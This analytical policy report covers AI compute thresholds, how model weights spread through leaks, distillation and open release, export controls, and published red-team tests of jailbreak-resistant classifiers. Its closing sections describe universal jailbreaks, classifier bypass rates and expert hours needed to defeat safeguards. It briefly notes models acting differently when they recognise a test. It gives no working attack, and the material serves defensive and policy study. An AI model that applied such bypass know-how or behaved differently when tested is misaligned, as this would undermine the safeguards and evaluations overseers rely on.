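*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures how much less compute a given capability needs each year. A single benchmark is of little use for this because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50 per cent when the two are equal. Because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can place old and new models on one scale.

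The next step was to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

Capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of using more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

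This estimate is very uncertain. The three families give about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold result but had no strong reason to exclude it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold. Progress was slower in the previous decade. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the training compute needed for image recognition fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

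The table shows what three of these rates would do to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Needed after three years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Twentyfold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

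Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as many operations every year, the cost of a fixed capability falls almost eightfold a year. At that rate, someone with $1 million could afford in a little over two years what costs $100 million today.

That calculation may overstate what small groups can achieve. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A rate measured among leading models may therefore not apply to a $1 million project. But small groups can benefit from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because much of the compute behind them was used outside the final training run. A legal threshold can also understate the compute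 behind a distilled model unless it includes what was used to produce the training data.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic published direct evidence that the American thresholds miss leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

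SB 53 still covers a company like Anthropic, because a developer that has trained one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer. If its revenue is high enough, it must also maintain a safety framework. But it has to publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold. Reports on other models are voluntary.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. Such a developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Controls on access to chips could therefore remain partly effective after a compute threshold for individual models had lost most of its effect.

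### Pretraining loss as an alternative measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. Unlike a compute count, the loss reflects improvements in methods as well as in scale.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models for the evaluation organisation METR and found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the plausible range is four to ten times, and measures of overall capability did not speed up as much.

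One possible explanation, suggested in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed compute and research all at once. Compute is still a decent proxy for progress in pretraining if extra compute caused most of the change, but the proxy is getting worse quickly if better methods caused it. Outsiders would need to know each model's training compute to tell which was the main cause.

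Loss also misses what happens after pretraining. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. A limit on loss would also be easy to game, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer could let the loss rise at almost no commercial cost.

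### Computation at answer time

Models such as o1 and o3 also use more compute when answering a question. They write out a long chain of reasoning first, and a user can have them make many attempts. Compute thresholds do not count these operations because they happen after training.

Generating an answer takes far less computation than training. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter it uses, since its weights are not being updated. For DeepSeek's V3, that is about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Lengthening an answer from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the computation by a thousand, but the total is still less than a forty-millionth of what training took. Regulators could not detect this increase with a threshold on training compute, even if the longer answer solved a problem that the shorter one could not.

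Models may also differ in how much they gain from longer answers. METR suggests this as a reason why OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while capability indices have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this hypothesis is right, two models with equal training compute could pose quite different risks once users gave them more time. Only a developer that runs its own model can limit long or repeated attempts.

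### Small biological models

Models that learn from DNA or protein sequences can be relevant to weapons but use far too little training compute to reach a general threshold, like the drug-discovery model that ran on an old laptop. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the formula above, which is less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. AlphaFold 2, the protein model that led to a Nobel Prize, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations.

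The 2023 executive order tried to address this with a lower threshold for biological models. The threshold would have covered Evo 2 but not AlphaFold 2 or the first version of Evo, which was trained with roughly 10^22 operations. In 2025, researchers used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses do not infect people and may help treat infections, but the work shows that a model trained with far less compute than frontier general AI models can do significant biological design.

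A lower threshold for biological models, such as 10^22 operations, would cover projects that spend only about $14,000 on computing. A rule for these models would probably work better if it were based on their training data and what they can design. Such a rule would be harder to administer because it requires expert judgement, but regulators can learn very little about a specialised model from its size.

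### Thresholds as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to identify which models need further scrutiny. California's law requires officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute count does well on all three. Developers can estimate it before buying any computing time, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

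Flagging a harmless model by mistake is also fairly cheap when the only consequence is a test. If a thorough safety evaluation costs $1 million, that is less than 1 per cent of the computing bill for a model trained with 10^26 operations. At 10^23 operations, the evaluation would cost about seven times as much as the training. The argument for a cheap filter is therefore stronger for a high threshold than for a low one.

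The larger problem is that a compute threshold can miss important models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about risks that can inform later policy. If important models fall below the threshold, the law produces less of that evidence, and regulators may not notice the gap. The European system handles this better because the Commission can add a model that falls below its compute threshold.

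Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the world's leading developers should follow the frontier, and may have to rise. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the American order appeared in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 by December 2026. That much computing costs about $550,000, so a threshold set there would cover many small companies.

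Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, 机器之心 reports. This would bring more of the current leading models under the American laws, while a revenue test would still protect small companies. But at the sixfold rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress. California's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend a new definition, so even a good recommendation may be out of date by the time the legislature acts.

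### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead attach duties to what a model can do. Some developers already voluntarily specify dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological weapons, and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum describes one possible test, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack to measure how much the model helps them. This measures the danger much more directly than a count of operations does, and it could apply to a small biological model as well as a large chatbot.

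Testing a model's capabilities is slower than measuring its training compute, and the results are easier to dispute. The developer must train the model before anyone can test it, and weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Of four recent Claude models in Anthropic's alignment audit, Fable 5.2 had the best behaviour but also the highest awareness of being tested, so its good result is harder to interpret.

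Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has a sound scale. Unlike a degree of temperature, a gain of one point may represent a large improvement in one part of the scale and a trivial one in another. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but less serious for a legal trigger, which only needs to separate models above a certain level from models below it. A general index could still set that level wrongly for biology, because a model may be excellent at programming and mediocre at laboratory advice.

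Kaplan favours combining such an index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI contributes to its own development. He argues that capability scores are harder to manipulate than loss, since a developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results. This argument is persuasive for general abilities that customers pay for, but weaker for knowledge of dangerous biology, because few customers would care if a model lacked it.

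### Triggers based on the company

Another option is to regulate the developer as a whole. California already does this in part through its revenue test. Legislators originally proposed a figure of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

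Company-based rules suit developers whose important work is no longer one enormous training run, because the rules can cover several medium-sized models, experiments and systems that staff use internally. Accountants can also verify spending more easily than scientists can agree on a capability score. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose that companies log every use of their computing power. They designed this logging to verify a slowdown in AI development, and estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. The same records could help a regulator find models that a single-run threshold had missed.

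But a company's wealth doesn't establish whether its models are dangerous. Revenue also lags behind ability, because a new developer could spend heavily on training before it sold anything. Spending is a better test in that respect, but neither test would cover a university group that trained a biological model for a few hundred thousand dollars.

California may eventually rely less on any of these thresholds. In November 2026, state officials recommended baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Universal standards would cover the small developers that thresholds miss, but requiring the same testing from everyone would impose large costs on thousands of harmless projects. A short check for hazardous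 biological data or functions, with full testing only for models that fail it, would cost much less.

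## Evidence on how model weights spread

Rules on training compute apply to developers, who are few and easy to find. Once training ends, control depends on who has the weights. One company holds them until they are released. Websites that host the released files can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere.

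A capability can spread beyond its developer in three ways. Someone can steal the weights, the developer can publish them, or a competitor can train its own model on the first model's answers. Securing the weights does not prevent the third.

### Theft and leaks

Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The closest cases are leaks by people who had permission to use a model. In early 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. A year later, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of the French developer's models. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets that covered the company's AI chips and data-centre software but not model weights.

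This record is weaker evidence of good security than it seems. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never notice. A spy agency would have no reason to announce a theft, and a company that discovered one might keep quiet too.

Weights are also small compared with what they cost to make. DeepSeek's V3 weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A gigabit-per-second connection could send them out of a data centre in about an hour and a half. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the transfer would take about 65 days, which gives security staff far more time to notice it.

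RAND, an American research organisation, grades security by the attackers it should defeat. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues there, defines five levels:

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
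| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting weights against the attackers in the third level, while others have made no public commitment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections should stop most criminal groups, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels as targets that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't easily check these statements, because publishing details of the defences would help thieves.

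Insiders are a particular problem because developers need many people to work with their models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, proposes having staff work through software interfaces, so that few people can reach the weights on their own. The company could then concentrate on securing the interfaces. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing data centres and hardware supply chains would take years, and companies lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

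The third level would already be valuable against terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to have the skills of a major spy agency. It would offer much less protection against a state that wanted to avoid the cost of developing a leading model.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can distill a model by opening accounts and asking it many questions, without breaking into the developer's systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was allegedly responsible for about 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Across all three developers, the average was roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so a single account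 might not look suspicious.

OpenAI has made similar accusations, and so did the White House in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies, MeriTalk reports. The agencies believe distillation is "the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

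DeepSeek has denied part of this, telling reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from those models. Distillation is also a normal technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate when developers use it on their own models, and the American agencies accept that it is useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Critics also say Anthropic is in a poor position to complain because it agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

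The accusations of large-scale copying are believable, but the published numbers do not show that copying is central to anyone's strategy. If the average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain about 32 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Copied answers might still matter a great deal late in training, when developers use far fewer examples and care more about their quality. Measuring the effect of copied answers would require access to the Chinese companies' training data.

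Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may not copy every skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's model is much weaker than American models at offensive cyber tasks. This makes sense if American developers block the most dangerous answers, because a competitor cannot train on answers it never receives. Filters on hosted models could therefore slow the spread of a dangerous skill even when they fail to stop distillation.

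Developers have few good ways to stop distillation. Their terms of service forbid it, but a contract is hard to enforce against someone in another country using a false identity. American copyright law helps little because it does not protect text without a human author. Stricter identity checks would make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but they would also inconvenience honest customers.

### How far open models lag behind

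The evidence on open release is much better because anyone can test the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Government testers tend to find a longer lag. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that DeepSeek's own report rated the model more favorably. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months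 for most of 2025.

The choice of tests explains some of this disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its answers may end up in their training data by accident. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, the Chinese open-weight model scored 75 per cent on a public programming benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On a private one, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. The private test may also be harder, so preparation probably doesn't explain all of the wider gap.

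| Open models tested | Type of ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | General | About 8 months |
| Best models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (UK AISI) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

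This lag limits what weight security can achieve against small groups. If a developer protects its best model perfectly but another company publishes an equally capable one six months later, the first developer has delayed a criminal group's access by six months. The delay helps if defenders use the time well, but it is much less than the security measures alone might suggest.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives an example of a short delay. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

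Defenders may struggle to keep up with an open model even if it is not the best available. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. Such models also become easier to run. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

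Open release is already common for AI tools in biology. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, 82.5 per cent of which had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier ones.

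### Official tests of Chinese open models

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that had no such purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. These results understate how easily the model can be misused, because people who run it on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

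A month later, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this is good evidence of a threat to small, badly protected companies but weak evidence of a threat to a large bank.

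Kimi K3 still trailed the leading models on the hardest exploits. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. They could warn people about the model, but neither had the power to stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from releasing it.

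### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough if the developer plans to publish its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. Researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from learning dangerous information.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and resisted retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added later. But the models were much smaller than leading ones, and filtering does not stop a model from using information somebody gives it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that filtering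 may remove beneficial abilities.

Filtering training data has been less reliable for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained the model on some of the missing data, which gave it a modest ability to work with those viruses. An attacker must still find suitable data and know how to use it, which would stop some people but probably not a well-equipped laboratory.

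Making safeguards permanent is harder still. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives its lowest rating for technological readiness to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, which means researchers don't even have a working prototype. Shah and colleagues likewise call completely removing a dangerous capability "elusive".

Developers can test how dangerous a modified model would be. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. This tests the risk much better than asking the original model dangerous questions. However, it covers only the methods OpenAI tried, and people will still have the weights when better methods appear.

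### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights under American export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending their weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open one.

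American export law generally doesn't cover published information, so exempting open models was legally convenient. But the exemption meant that a developer who might have needed a licence to put its weights in a single foreign data centre could have published them worldwide without one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect. The bureau argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries it treated as second-tier partners. As a result, no enforcement record exists for judging controls on weights.

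Even if the rule had stayed in place, its compute threshold would probably have missed some leading models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, though it calls this figure speculative.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to control the export of software that people could copy at almost no cost. For much of the 1990s, it treated strong encryption programs as weapons. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan.

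The engineer Phil Karn exposed a similar inconsistency when the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code. A federal judge upheld the decision in 1996. But in *Bernstein*, an appeals court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before a new ruling. A few months later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional.

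It is unclear how much these cases would help a developer who wanted to publish dangerous weights. Programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. A government would also have a stronger argument for restricting a model with proven weapons capabilities than for restricting a program that keeps messages private.

The encryption rules left lasting security weaknesses. American companies could export products with deliberately weak encryption, often using keys of only 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough to try them all. In 1995, a French student broke one such message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Web servers continued to support export-grade encryption long after the law stopped requiring it. In 2015, researchers discovered two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that allowed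 attackers to force some modern connections to use this weak encryption. FREAK affected more than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted.

Open models could cause a similar problem, since software companies build them into products and may never replace them. The House committee points out that a model can be renamed and passed between products without anyone disclosing its origin, which makes it harder to find than Chinese telecoms equipment. But a model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge does not endanger its users the way weak encryption did. The history is therefore a better argument against publishing models with security flaws than against filtering their training data.

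*The Open-Weight Paradox* compares model weights to encryption software. The comparison is convincing for weights that a developer has published, but much less so for weights still on its servers, because very few organisations can train a leading model, whereas a few skilled programmers can write encryption software anywhere.

### Benefits of open release

Open models let people with little money build on work they could not afford to do themselves. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers instead of sending patients' data to another company.

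Competition is another benefit of open release. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Chinese open models are far cheaper to use than leading American ones. The House committee found that American companies choose them for their price, performance and flexibility. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that they could weaken the American lead in AI. For customers, this competition is a sign that open release works. The House committee considers the Chinese models dangerous, but even it recommends building an American alternative.

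Public weights also make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the British and American institutes tested it, and the institutes could run only some of their evaluations. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

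Most of these benefits remain if a developer waits a few months before publishing. Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth $100 million a month more than offering it only through the developer's website. Three months of extra testing would then cost $300 million. If the tests had a 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $50 billion, they would save $500 million on average. The delay would be worthwhile unless a comparable open model was already available for an attacker to use instead.

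Developers can use this exception to justify a long series of risky releases. They often assess marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds to the danger from existing ones. Bengio and colleagues note that small increases can add up. If each release raises the risk by 10 per cent, ten releases raise it by about 160 per cent, even though no single release looks especially dangerous. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would have to apply to developers in every country that can train such models.

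China would be the most important country to include. The House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American companies would lose some cheap, useful software, but the lag between open and closed models would probably grow more than it has under any American policy.

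## Adversarial tests of filters on model outputs

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse a request, study an account's history or close the account. Experts recruited by developers and governments have spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. The results are good evidence that the best filters have become harder to beat, but weak evidence that any would stop a skilled and patient group.

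### Safeguards on a hosted model

Developers first train the model to decline dangerous requests. This training alone is fragile, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of dangerous requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

Most leading developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the question, the answer or both, and stop replies that look dangerous. Developers have to decide how readily the classifiers block requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then tends to reach only material within this margin.

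When Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model for the general public, blocks a request about biology or computer security, a less capable Claude model answers instead. After a false alarm, an honest user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer, which is a much smaller loss than a refusal.

Account monitoring can catch misuse that a check on one exchange would miss. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work, and one reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying a virus. Each request could look legitimate on its own, so Anthropic had to consider them together. Anthropic can ban such users, but they can return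 by opening another account under a false name, as the distillation campaigns did thousands of times.

Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic required customers to accept 30 days of data retention when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this had harmed its relations with them. By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible businesses could use the model with no retention until a new system was ready. Under that system, customers will store the records themselves and do any human review by default. Anthropic still expects to detect misuse, but a company that intended to misuse the model would normally be the one reviewing its own records.

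### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

The first large published test was Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester found a universal jailbreak for an early version, but it refused too many harmless questions for everyday use. A more practical version, tested on 10,000 computer-generated attacks, cut their success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added nearly a quarter to the cost of running the model.

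The 3,000 hours and the low refusal rate therefore come from tests of different systems. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a practical version in February 2025, four people got answers to all eight test questions within about a week, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that generation with three newer designs. Testers again had eight questions, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI models graded the answers. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the protected model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

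| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The final system adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, down from about 23 per cent for the previous generation, so a developer can no longer plausibly argue that such filters are too expensive. The system keeps costs low by running a check that needs very little compute on the model's internal activity during every exchange, and sending only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier.

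The gain in strength is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the system were only as strong as the previous generation, they should have found between three and four vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. Even then, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The difference from the design in the third row could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and some of the questions and rewards changed between tests.

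Refusals also fell by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. The fairer comparison is with their own version of the previous generation, which had a rate of 0.073 per cent, making the drop about a third.

Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak depends heavily on who is looking. Testers in the reward programme found none for the design in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

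Some jailbreaks that get past a filter also make the model's answers much worse. Two that worked on the previous generation cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. But the difference between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak would reduce the score less, so developers can't rely on this effect.

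### How long an expert needs

Government testers have measured safeguards by the time it takes to defeat them. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would extract answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new jailbreak. The time increased about fortyfold, but two systems are too few to project a trend from.

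Less encouragingly, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

Biology may be easier to protect because fewer honest people need the most dangerous answers. A filter can block detailed questions about making a biological weapon without bothering many customers, while a question about a flaw in a program could come from anyone who maintains software. Developers have also put more work into safeguards for biology. More capable models are not reliably safer, since general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attacks in the institute's data. Resistance seems to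 depend mainly on the developer's effort, which a regulator could demand.

Seven hours of expert work costs $1,400 at an assumed $200 an hour, which a state or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford. The effort required could stop a novice, who the institute expects would need far longer, unless someone published a working jailbreak. The developer of a hosted model can then fix the weakness, so the danger depends partly on how quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak.

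These tests measure whether the model complies with a request. They do not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a beginner could use it, which laboratory trials would need to test.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Suppose that one request in a million is harmful and a filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Even if the filter catches every harmful request, it flags about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. Halving the false alarm rate still leaves about 500. A flag is therefore a reasonable basis for withholding one answer, but a very poor basis for banning the user or calling the police.

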